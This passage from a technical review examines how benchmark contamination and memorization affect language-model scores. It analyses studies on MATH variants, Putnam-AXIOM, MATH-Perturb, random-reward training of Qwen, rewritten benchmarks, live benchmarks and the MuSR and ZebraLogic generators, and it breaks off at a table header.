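GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (25.98%), and for 541 (10.82%) it also solved the new versions. Its reasoning gap was therefore (1,299 − 541) / 1,299 = 58.35%, the smallest of any model tested. The largest was 80.31%. Of the 541 problems, 239 had no slots to vary, so their new versions were identical to the originals. Without those 239, GPT-4 solved the new versions of 302 of the remaining 1,060 problems, and its gap rises to 71.5%.

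A model can have a large reasoning gap without any contamination. Suppose it has never seen MATH and solves every version of every problem with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It scores 80% on the originals, but it solves all four versions of a problem only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Its reasoning gap is (80 − 41) / 80, or 49%, although the new versions are no harder for it than the old ones. In general, with success probability p and k new versions, the gap is

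1 − pᵏ.

With three new versions, a 75% success rate is enough to produce GPT-4's 58% gap. Comparing the model's average score on the new versions with its score on the originals would give a gap of zero.

Independent slips probably don't explain most of GPT-4's gap. If they did, the gap would be about 25% with one new version, 44% with two and 58% with three. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was already close to its final value with one new version. A model that failed one new version of a problem therefore tended to fail the others too. Results on instances of the same template are similarly correlated in GSM-Symbolic.

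Either memorization of the original problems or lucky guesses on them would cause this pattern. The researchers did not ask for step-by-step work, so models often had to answer directly. One problem asks for the smallest positive n at which n² − n + 41 and the next value of the same formula share a factor. The answer, 41, appears in the question, so a model could have guessed it. Models solved the original, but none solved the new versions.

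Faulty templates would also make a model fail every new version. In one original problem, two spinners have four and five numbered sections, and the question asks for the probability that the product of two spins is a two-digit even number. The published code can use five-digit numbers and ask about ten-digit products. It also adds up to five extra labels to the first spinner while still describing it as having "four equal sections", so most instances contradict themselves. GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, which the prompt allowed when it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious. But "no solution" is a defensible answer when the question gives seven labels for a spinner with four sections.

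### Putnam-AXIOM

The Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, is much harder. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 of its problems and provides code to vary 100 of them. For 37 problems, the code changes constants and the answer. For the other 63, it changes only variable names and some of the wording, so a memorized answer would still be correct.

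All the tested models tended to do worse on the variations, but the size of the drop is unclear for the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The abstract reports a relative drop of 46.8%, but the results section reports 17%. The 46.8% figure is based on the model's 41.9% score on all 522 problems, not just the 100 that have variations, so 17% is probably the better comparison.

Gulati and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model by fine-tuning it until it had memorized many of the originals. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the 100 originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. The gap grew from 11 to 47 points, which shows that altered problems can reveal heavy memorization. The model also seems to have often failed to recognize lightly reworded problems. If it had solved the 63 renamed problems at the same rate as the originals, it would have gotten about 50 right, more than its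 total of 33 on all 100 variations.

### Changes that break the method

A model can solve a problem with changed numbers by repeating a method it doesn't understand. To test for this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 doctoral students edit 279 level-5 MATH problems in two ways. Both kinds of edit change little of the text. A simple edit changes the answer but keeps the method, while a hard edit changes the problem so that the original method no longer works.

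In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and someone picks three of them at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

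Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the edited problem to the original and answered 1/12. It got the problem wrong in ten of 20 attempts, three times by making this mistake. Recalling the original answer and applying the original method both lead to 1/12 here, whereas the original method still gives the right answer when the edit is simple.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
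| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Simple edits lowered most scores only slightly. Huang and colleagues see this as progress since the reasoning gaps of 58% to 80% in 2024, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams tested. GPT-4-turbo, which is closely related to GPT-4, lost only 3% of its original score when it could work step by step and was tested on one new version instead of three.

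The edited problems also provide a control, because 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Developers may legitimately train on the training set, so models are more likely to have memorized those problems. The same people edited both groups, so any extra difficulty from the edits should affect both about equally. Across the 18 models, simple edits lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems.

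MetaMath-13B accounts for part of this difference. Its developers trained it on rewritten versions of MATH's training problems. Simple edits cut its score on the training problems from 32.3% to 7.3%, while its score on the test problems rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Without MetaMath-13B, the average drop on the training problems is 3.0 points. All the models faced the same problems, so chance differences between the two groups of problems could explain some of that drop. The near-zero drop on the test problems suggests that memorizing them added little to most of these models' scores, though they may still have been in the training data.

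All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but Huang and colleagues designed those edits to require more difficult mathematics, so the drop alone is weak evidence of memorization. The researchers also examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to a memorized method or assumption. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. o1-mini made one such error in 5 of 20 attempts at the same problem. The original problem asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, while the edited version asks only for the smallest. In those five attempts, o1-mini found the two numbers that work, 10 and 13, and gave both.

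Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped nearly all models on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models had a net gain below 5 points. Some models therefore misapplied a method they had just been shown, not only methods they might have learned in training.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which rewords problems but keeps their answers, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on 65 MATH originals and 96.9% on 260 reworded versions, a difference of about one problem in 65. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 86.1% to 78.1%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) leaderboard with 96.4%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores were close to the maximum.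 Scores this high leave little room for memorization to produce a gap between public and fresh problems. Hard edits leave more room, but people have to write each one.

### Cut-off problems

In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, while Meta's Llama models did not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized the test and that the training made it recall the answers.

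They first tested whether each model could complete cut-off problems, as Anand later did. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact ending of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate fell to zero. Its rate also fell on the AIME, an annual American competition, from 20% for the 2024 problems to zero for the 2025 problems.

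| Test and model | Exact ending from first 60% | Correct answer from first 60% | Correct answer from full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | not reported | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The exact endings are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. The comparison of answers is weaker evidence. Llama3.1-8B could hardly solve even the full MATH-500 problems, so we can learn little about memorization from its 2.4% on the cut-off ones. The instruction-tuned Llama, which got 15.0% right, is a fairer comparison. Similarly, Qwen could solve only 7% of the full LiveMathBench problems, so it could not have scored much on the cut-off ones unless it had memorized them.

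The completion rate also depends on how much of the problem the model is given. Given the first 80%, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of LiveMathBench problems exactly, close to the rate that Anand found for unseen contest problems. On MATH-500, Llama completed 17.8%, so either Llama's training data also included some of the test or MATH-500 endings are easier to predict.

The newer Qwen3 models show the same signs of contamination, but post-training largely hides them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B reproduced the ending for 43.6% of problems, compared with 7.4% for the post-trained version.

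### Random arithmetic and random rewards

To get problems that Qwen could not have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then repeatedly joins two shorter expressions with a randomly chosen plus, minus, times or division sign. They generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. A five-step example is

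45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

A model would almost never match such an answer to every decimal place, so a verifier that accepts only exact answers would give it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore rewarded answers for being close. If a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

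r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

In the example, an answer of 8,000 earns 0.47. An answer of 8,586 earns 0.9998, but a model can get it by adding 45² and 81² and ignoring everything in between, so a "five-step" problem can require much less than five steps of work.

For the training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and an algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Wu and colleagues trained on 700 five-step problems and tested on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. They compared three kinds of reward:

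- **Correct rewards** steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.
- **Random rewards**, which on MATH-500 amount to a coin flip for each answer, made training unstable. Any gains were small on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones.
- **Inverted rewards**, which pay more for worse answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

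On MATH-500, by contrast, random rewards clearly raised Qwen's score. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if general mathematical ability explained the gain, random rewards should also help on clean problems. The rewards did not help there, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the gain came from contamination.

This conclusion would follow if the two tests differed only in contamination, but they differ in several other ways.

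| | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Could Qwen2.5 have seen the problems? | Yes | No |
| Task | Competition problems | Evaluating one long expression |
| Typical answer | A short number or formula | A long decimal |
| Measure of success | Share of answers that are correct | Average closeness to the answer |

A competition problem often has a neat solution that a model may already produce some of the time, and training could make it do so more often. Long arithmetic offers fewer such shortcuts. A closer comparison would use altered versions of the MATH problems, such as the snapshots that Srivastava and colleagues published. If random rewards only help a model recall answers, they should raise scores on the original problems but not on the altered versions.

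The prompt format also affects the score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 without the standard chat template (the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns) and 50.6% with it. The gains from training mostly brought the model back to the higher figure. Wu and colleagues interpret this as recall of memorized answers, but training may also have taught the model to handle the template.

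### Random rewards on other clean problems

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the contamination explanation on clean problems that models could already partly solve. They used the Operation tasks from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark. Each task defines a new mathematical symbol and requires a calculation with it. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any of these tasks word for word when given part of the text. They trained both models on other puzzles, and on mathematics problems for MATH-500, with several kinds of reward, including a format reward for presenting an answer in the required form, whether or not it is correct.

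| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, Logic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 46.4 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 70.0 |
| Format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 6.8 | 31.5 | 68.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards helped both models on the Operation tasks, so contamination is not necessary for the effect. On KOR-Bench's Logic tasks, which Qwen could rarely solve, only correct rewards helped. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that random or incorrect rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has but can't give it a new one. That fits most of the results, but on another uncontaminated set that the researchers expected to behave like Operation, incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score from 17.2% to 12.8%.

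The format row suggests that formatting alone explains part of the gains. On MATH-500, the format reward raised Qwen's score by 14.5 points, almost as much as the 16.7 points from random rewards. On the Operation tasks, the format reward raised Llama's score by 8.4 points, and random rewards raised it by 8.8. Formatting explains less of Qwen's improvement on Operation, where the format reward added 10.0 points and random rewards added 26.4.

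Random rewards can have an effect because the training algorithm limits how much each update can change the probability of a token, or piece of text, in this case to 20% up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops an increase. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, including memorized answers. But the same mechanism would also strengthen a familiar method or the usual answer format.

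Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They calculate that the bias from the limit is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and argue that the limit instead makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself improve them. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Their evidence is weaker than the Operation results because they too tested mainly on MATH-500, and because some of their models were distilled from others, which can pass on contamination.

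### Looking for memorized answers inside Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards, focusing on questions that only the trained version answered correctly. When they restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained version, its accuracy on a set of these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while its accuracy on a comparison set barely changed. They concluded that these layers trigger the recall of memorized answers.

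However, Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they set out to show. A model could also improve by learning to present its answers properly. The original model solved 78% of the supposedly leaked questions in this experiment, even though the researchers had selected them as questions it got wrong. It could evidently answer most of them already, whether through memory or skill. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which they consider clean, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute those gains to better formatting and existing abilities.

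They then ran a more selective test, in which a small classifier read the model's activity in layer 19 and flagged prompts that looked leaked. For the flagged prompts only, they halved the activity of 50 neurons that they had linked to recall. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 wrong again. On four newer tests, the classifier flagged only 3 of 330 problems.

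This links about 15% of the gains to the suspected recall mechanism. The other 109 gains may come from memories stored elsewhere or may not involve memorized answers at all. The newer tests can't show whether halving these neurons would also disrupt solutions that don't rely on recall, because the intervention almost never ran on them. Some reassurance comes from an earlier experiment in which Yan and colleagues turned selected neurons up or down on every prompt. Accuracy on the contaminated tests moved by about 4 points in the expected direction, with no consistent pattern on the clean test.

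## Rewriting and refreshing old benchmarks under controlled contamination

Nobody outside Alibaba could compare Qwen2.5-Math with a version that had not been trained on MATH-500, so it was hard to tell how much of its score came from memorization. Researchers can make this kind of comparison by training a model that seems uncontaminated on a test, then checking whether an updated version of the test removes the effect of that training. *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 ways of updating existing questions like this and found none satisfactory. Two studies of programming tests reported more favorable results. Other evaluators replace old questions with newer ones.

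### Making a contaminated model

Sun and colleagues tested 14 open models for contamination with three checks. The first looks at the words in a test question to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since a model that has memorized the question should find few of its words unlikely. The second tests whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. The third hides a wrong answer option and has the model fill it in. Four models failed at least one check, which left ten with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

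The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), GSM8K and RepliQA, which has questions about invented people and places. RepliQA needed no check because its facts are fictional and it came out only in December 2024. For the other four, passing the checks does not prove that the training data was clean. Qwen2.5-14B narrowly passed the order test on three of them, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.08.

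The researchers then contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild recipe, the model trained for one pass on three copies of the benchmark mixed with 20,000 general training examples. In the intensive recipe, it trained for three passes on the benchmark alone. The model saw each question three times under both recipes. Even the mild recipe is strong compared with an accidental leak in pre-training, since GSM8K questions made up about a sixth of the mixture. The intensive recipe raised GSM8K scores by 3.3 to 54.7 points, depending on the model.

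### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Earlier studies often judged an update by average scores. If the contaminated model's score on the updated test matched the clean model's score on the original, the update had apparently worked. Sun and colleagues instead compare the results question by question. Let H be the share of questions on which two lists of right and wrong marks differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original, clean model on updated)

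resistance = 1 − H(clean model on updated, contaminated model on updated).

Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the update. Resistance is high if training on the original questions doesn't change the results on the updated ones. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original test | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
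| Contaminated model, original test | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% |
| Clean model, updated test | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Contaminated model, updated test | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |

The clean model's marks change on Q3 and Q4, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On the updated test, the two models differ on Q1 and Q5, so resistance is also 0.6. Leaving the test unchanged would give a fidelity of 1 and the same resistance, because the models differ on Q4 and Q5 of the original. The update therefore lowers fidelity without improving resistance. It still looks perfect when judged by average scores, because it brings the contaminated model down from 100% to the clean model's 60%.

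Average scores mislead here because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, found the same flaw in evaluations of a different remedy, which suppresses memorized answers as the model generates its answer. If the remedy leaves a model's chance of success 0.3 too high on half the questions and 0.3 too low on the other half, the average is correct even though the chance of success is wrong on every question.

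Hou and colleagues also object to giving each question a single right-or-wrong mark, because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it succeeds with probability p, two independent attempts get different marks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. The objection also applies to the resistance scores, at least where models had to write out an answer. After the mild recipe, Falcon3-10B's score on the original GSM8K questions rose by only 0.8 points, yet it failed 10.7% of the questions it had solved before. Some of these changes may come from the 20,000 general examples rather than the leak. Sun and colleagues report no comparison model trained on those examples alone, so low resistance partly reflects changes that any further training might cause.

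### Results for the 20 updates

Sixteen of the updates keep a question's meaning, including typing errors, synonyms, translation, shuffled answer options and combinations of these. The other four have GPT-4o write a new question based on the old one. For a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans, a synonym update changes the wording to the Sun's "impact", while one of the other four produces a question about the Moon and the tides.

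The table shows results after intensive contamination, averaged over the ten models. ITD adds an introductory passage and rewords the question and the answer options. MPA does the same, then adds wrong options and shuffles them. GSM8K has no answer options, so both methods change only the question there.

| Update | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | TruthfulQA fidelity | TruthfulQA resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance |
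|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.687 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.854 | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.922 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Introductory passage | 0.899 | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.673 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.791 | 0.742 | 0.811 | 0.771 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.790 | 0.761 |
| New question testing recall | 0.655 | 0.965 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

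Light edits barely changed resistance to contamination, and sometimes lowered it. ITD and MPA raised it significantly on some benchmarks, but none of the 16 rewrites did so on all five. The four methods that write new questions had significantly higher resistance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the only two benchmarks used to test them, but their fidelity was low, between 0.655 and 0.766. No method did well on both resistance and fidelity across the benchmarks.

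RepliQA looks like an exception, because translating it into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959 and kept fidelity at 0.962. But the high fidelity is weak evidence that the translation preserved the questions, since clean models could answer hardly any questions about invented facts in either language, and a model that fails both versions of a question counts as a match.

A fidelity of 0.655 is not much better than chance. If a clean model scored 75% on each of two unrelated tests and their questions were paired at random, it would get both questions right or both wrong in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the pairs. Low fidelity can also indicate a broken question. TruthfulQA includes a question about the age at which you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA added "in the United States" to the question, which made that answer wrong.

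Still, an evaluator who wants to measure a general skill needs new questions that are correct, test that skill and are about as hard as the old ones on average. The new questions don't each have to match an old one, so a test can meet these conditions with low fidelity. Sun and colleagues themselves note that low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad.

The study also covers only updates to existing questions. It excludes tests written from scratch as expensive and hard to automate, but neither objection applies to a program that generates arithmetic problems. None of the 20 updates used templates like GSM-Symbolic's, which change the numbers in a problem. Every update applied to GSM8K kept the original answer, so the results show that rewording is a weak defense but don't show how well generating new problems works.

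### Paraphrases compared with new questions

A paraphrase can still take away part of a contaminated model's advantage. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed existing results from deliberately contaminated versions of Llama 2, an open Meta model. When tested on paraphrases instead of the original questions, eight models trained on a leaked test lost an average of 18.7 points more than the clean base model did. The clean model's loss has to be subtracted because paraphrases can be harder than the originals. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models lost about 21 points for this reason.

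By contrast, paraphrasing removed almost none of the advantage in Singh's experiment with private facts. Each task had a unique key that the paraphrase left unchanged, so the model could always tell which fact applied. The effect of paraphrasing therefore depends on whether the model has memorized a wording or a fact, and whether it can still recognize the question.

Paraphrasing also fails to reveal contamination if the paraphrases have leaked. Xiao and Cheng found that contaminated models then did relatively worse on the originals, by 9.1 points, so the usual comparison of originals with paraphrases did not reveal the leak. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated questions revealed it, with a gap of 33.4 points.

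Switching from original to paraphrased questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models (correlation 0.997, where 1 is an identical order). Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination inflated these models' scores about equally. The paraphrase result alone is weak evidence for this, because an advantage that survives paraphrasing would also leave the ranking unchanged. The correlation of 0.972 with a ranking based on newly generated questions is better evidence. However, the models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and a single badly contaminated model can still change rank substantially. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K when paraphrases replaced the original questions.

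### Programming problems in a new disguise

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) gives a programming problem a new story but keeps its solution and tests. One original problem is to write a program that splits a string of words at commas and spaces. In the new version, a developer needs to break up social media posts to find keywords for recommendations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes the setting, gives each input a meaning in that setting, rewrites the problem and checks that the old solution still fits. With 50 settings and 50 contexts for each, every problem has up to 2,500 versions. In a manual check of a sample, 95% of the rewrites were consistent with the original.

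They then fine-tuned small models on a leaked test. The scores below are the chance that at least one of three attempts passes all the tests. For the rewritten problems, each attempt uses a different version.

| Model | Original, clean | Original, contaminated | Rewritten, clean | Rewritten, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 88% | 31% | 24% |

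Contamination roughly quadrupled the smaller model's score on the original problems but didn't raise its score on the rewritten ones. Scores on the rewritten problems fell, which suggests that the training damaged the models somewhat, and that damage could hide a gain from the leak. Chen and colleagues also tested models on a programming benchmark that they had not leaked. Scores on that benchmark stayed roughly stable as the amount of leaked data grew, as did scores on the rewritten problems, so any hidden gain is probably small.

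The old solution still passes the tests for every rewritten version, so rewriting protects against contamination only if the model doesn't recognize the problem under its new story. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters apparently didn't recognize it, but stronger ones might.

In CRUXEval, a model reads a short Python function and an input, then predicts what the function will return. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, made a dynamic version by changing how the functions look but not what they do. They renamed variables, wrote 5 as 7 − 2, replaced one kind of loop with another, and added conditions that are always true. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original test for 20 passes roughly tripled its score on that test. The fine-tuning had almost no effect on its score on a version that combined new names, rewritten numbers and changed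 loops.

The changes also made the test harder for models that nobody had deliberately contaminated. With the same combination, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 65.8% to 45.9%. Part of that drop may come from scoring a different set of functions. The original score covers all 800, but the researchers scored each change only on the functions it could alter. Only 306 contain a loop that can be changed, and only 455 contain a number that can be rewritten.

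These verdicts are more favorable than Sun and colleagues' largely because the standard is lower. Neither programming study compares marks question by question or requires the new version to be as easy as the old one. DeepSeek V3's two average scores differ by 20 points, so if they covered the same functions, the marks could match on at most 80% of them, and fidelity would be at most 0.8. Guan and colleagues count the lower scores as an advantage because they spread the models further apart.

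The experiments also differ in ways that make memorization easier to defeat. The contaminated models were small, and 20 passes over the same text may tie a model's memory closely to the exact wording. Three of the five benchmarks in the larger study are multiple choice, so a vague memory of the right option is enough to answer a paraphrased question. By contrast, DyCodeEval requires a complete program that passes every test, and CRUXEval requires the exact output of a function.

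### Replacing questions with newer ones

An evaluator can also avoid old questions altogether. LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes questions from recent mathematics contests, research papers, news articles and datasets. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of its 1,000 questions, so the whole test should be replaced in roughly six months. The team keeps new questions private for a month. It chooses which tasks to replace partly by age and partly by how easy they have become, so a model's scores from different months are not directly comparable.

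LiveCodeBench collects new problems and their dates from programming sites, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. A harder successor, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), collects problems when live contests open, before any solutions are online. It had 584 problems by April 2025, and specialists check that each is original.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, do without questions. They measure how well a base model predicts newly published text, such as fiction, news, research papers and code. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, because it needs only a short code for a likely next word. If p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, then

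compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes).

A text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that needs 480 bits to encode it has a compression rate of 6%. Lower rates are better. In July 2026, the researchers tested 80 models on 7,000 new texts. The best model in their main table, Gemma-4-31B, had an overall rate of 6.00%.

Compression on scientific papers and code correlated strongly with accuracy on MMLU (−0.88). This is only modest support for the method, since larger models tend to do better on both measures and MMLU is an old public test. The method also works only for base models, and it doesn't measure whether a model can follow instructions or solve a problem.

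### What a recent date guarantees

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its weights were released. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, applies this by testing previously released Qwen models on two contests from February 2026. The guarantee is weaker for a commercial model that its developer can update, because evaluators must rely on the developer's stated cutoff date.

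A recent publication date doesn't prove that a question is new, because a new collection may contain old contest problems. A C++ file published last month may consist largely of code that programmers have been copying for years. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen copies of their texts. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) add in *Benchmark Contamination* that an examiner may write a new medical question from an old case report that is in the training data, and that a new question may follow a familiar template. They also note that a model with web access may find the answer during the test, however recent the question is.

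Splitting problems by date also doesn't keep their difficulty constant. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares scores on contest problems from before and after each model's cutoff. All three models did better on the older problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest difference, at 14.4%. The researchers see this as a sign of contamination, but the scores would also differ this way if the recent problems were harder. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the collection, were recent enough to be clean for all three models, so chance could have a large effect on the results.

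Generation has different strengths:

| | Question written after the model's release | New instance from a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model memorized it? | No, if the question is truly new | Unlikely, if the generator has many possible instances |
| Has it trained on the same type of problem? | Possibly | Possibly, especially if the generator is public |
| Has it seen the facts behind the question? | Possibly | Rarely matters, because the problem usually contains all the facts |
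| Is the difficulty constant? | Often not | Easier to control, though new numbers or wording can change it |
| How many are available? | As many as contests, papers and news supply | Practically unlimited |

LiveBench combines recent material with generated algebra problems and zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns or likes what. Its zebra puzzles build on a generator that was already public, so a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar puzzles before LiveBench existed.

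## MuSR and ZebraLogic: training on other instances of the same template

To measure template leakage, researchers need to control what a model trains on. Spiesberger and colleagues did so with MuSR's mystery stories and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. Training on half of the MuSR stories raised a model's score on the other half by 21 points. The effect on ZebraLogic was much weaker.

### How the two benchmarks are generated

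Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) build each *MuSR* problem backwards from its solution. For a murder mystery, their program creates two suspects and picks one at random as the murderer. The murderer gets a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a fact that merely looks bad, such as belonging to a gang. GPT-4 then breaks each fact into smaller ones from which a reader could infer it. An opportunity to kill someone in a study might become a key to the study, and then the reason for having the key. Each step also relies on a piece of common sense that is left out of the story. The program rejects steps that give too much away, for example by using the word "motive". Finally, GPT-4 writes a chapter about each suspect, for a story of about 900 words.

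The published MuSR set has 250 murder mysteries and 506 problems of two other kinds. Sprague and colleagues argue that leaks matter less for a benchmark like this because anyone can generate new stories.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the rule that the murderer must have a means, a motive and an opportunity. Guessing would solve 50% of the mysteries. GPT-4 solved 65.6% when asked to think step by step, 80.4% when the prompt also explained the rule, and 86.0% when the prompt added one solved example.

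Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, also begin with a solution. Their program assigns names, drinks, hobbies and other attributes to a row of houses at random and writes down every clue that is true of the result. It then removes clues one at a time, using a solver to check that only one solution remains, until it can't remove any more. One puzzle with three houses has these six clues:

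- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbor on the left, so they can't live in the first house. The last clue rules out the second house, so Eric lives in the third and the cook lives in the second. Arnold must be the cook, which leaves Peter in the first house with the tea and the gardening.

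There are (N!)^M ways to fill a grid with N houses and M attributes, which is 216 for this puzzle and about 1.4 × 10^17 for six houses with six attributes. Lin and colleagues wanted a test that minimizes leakage, and a generator with this many solutions could supply new puzzles indefinitely. But their published benchmark is a file of 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes.

### Training on half of MuSR

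Spiesberger and colleagues split the murder mysteries into two halves of 125. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one half, using step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. In separate runs, they trained on semantic duplicates instead of the original stories. Some duplicates were new stories written from the same facts. Others also had new supporting details for one fact, or for every fact about the innocent suspect. As a control, they tested each model on True Detective, a collection of human-written mysteries.

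| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | True Detective |
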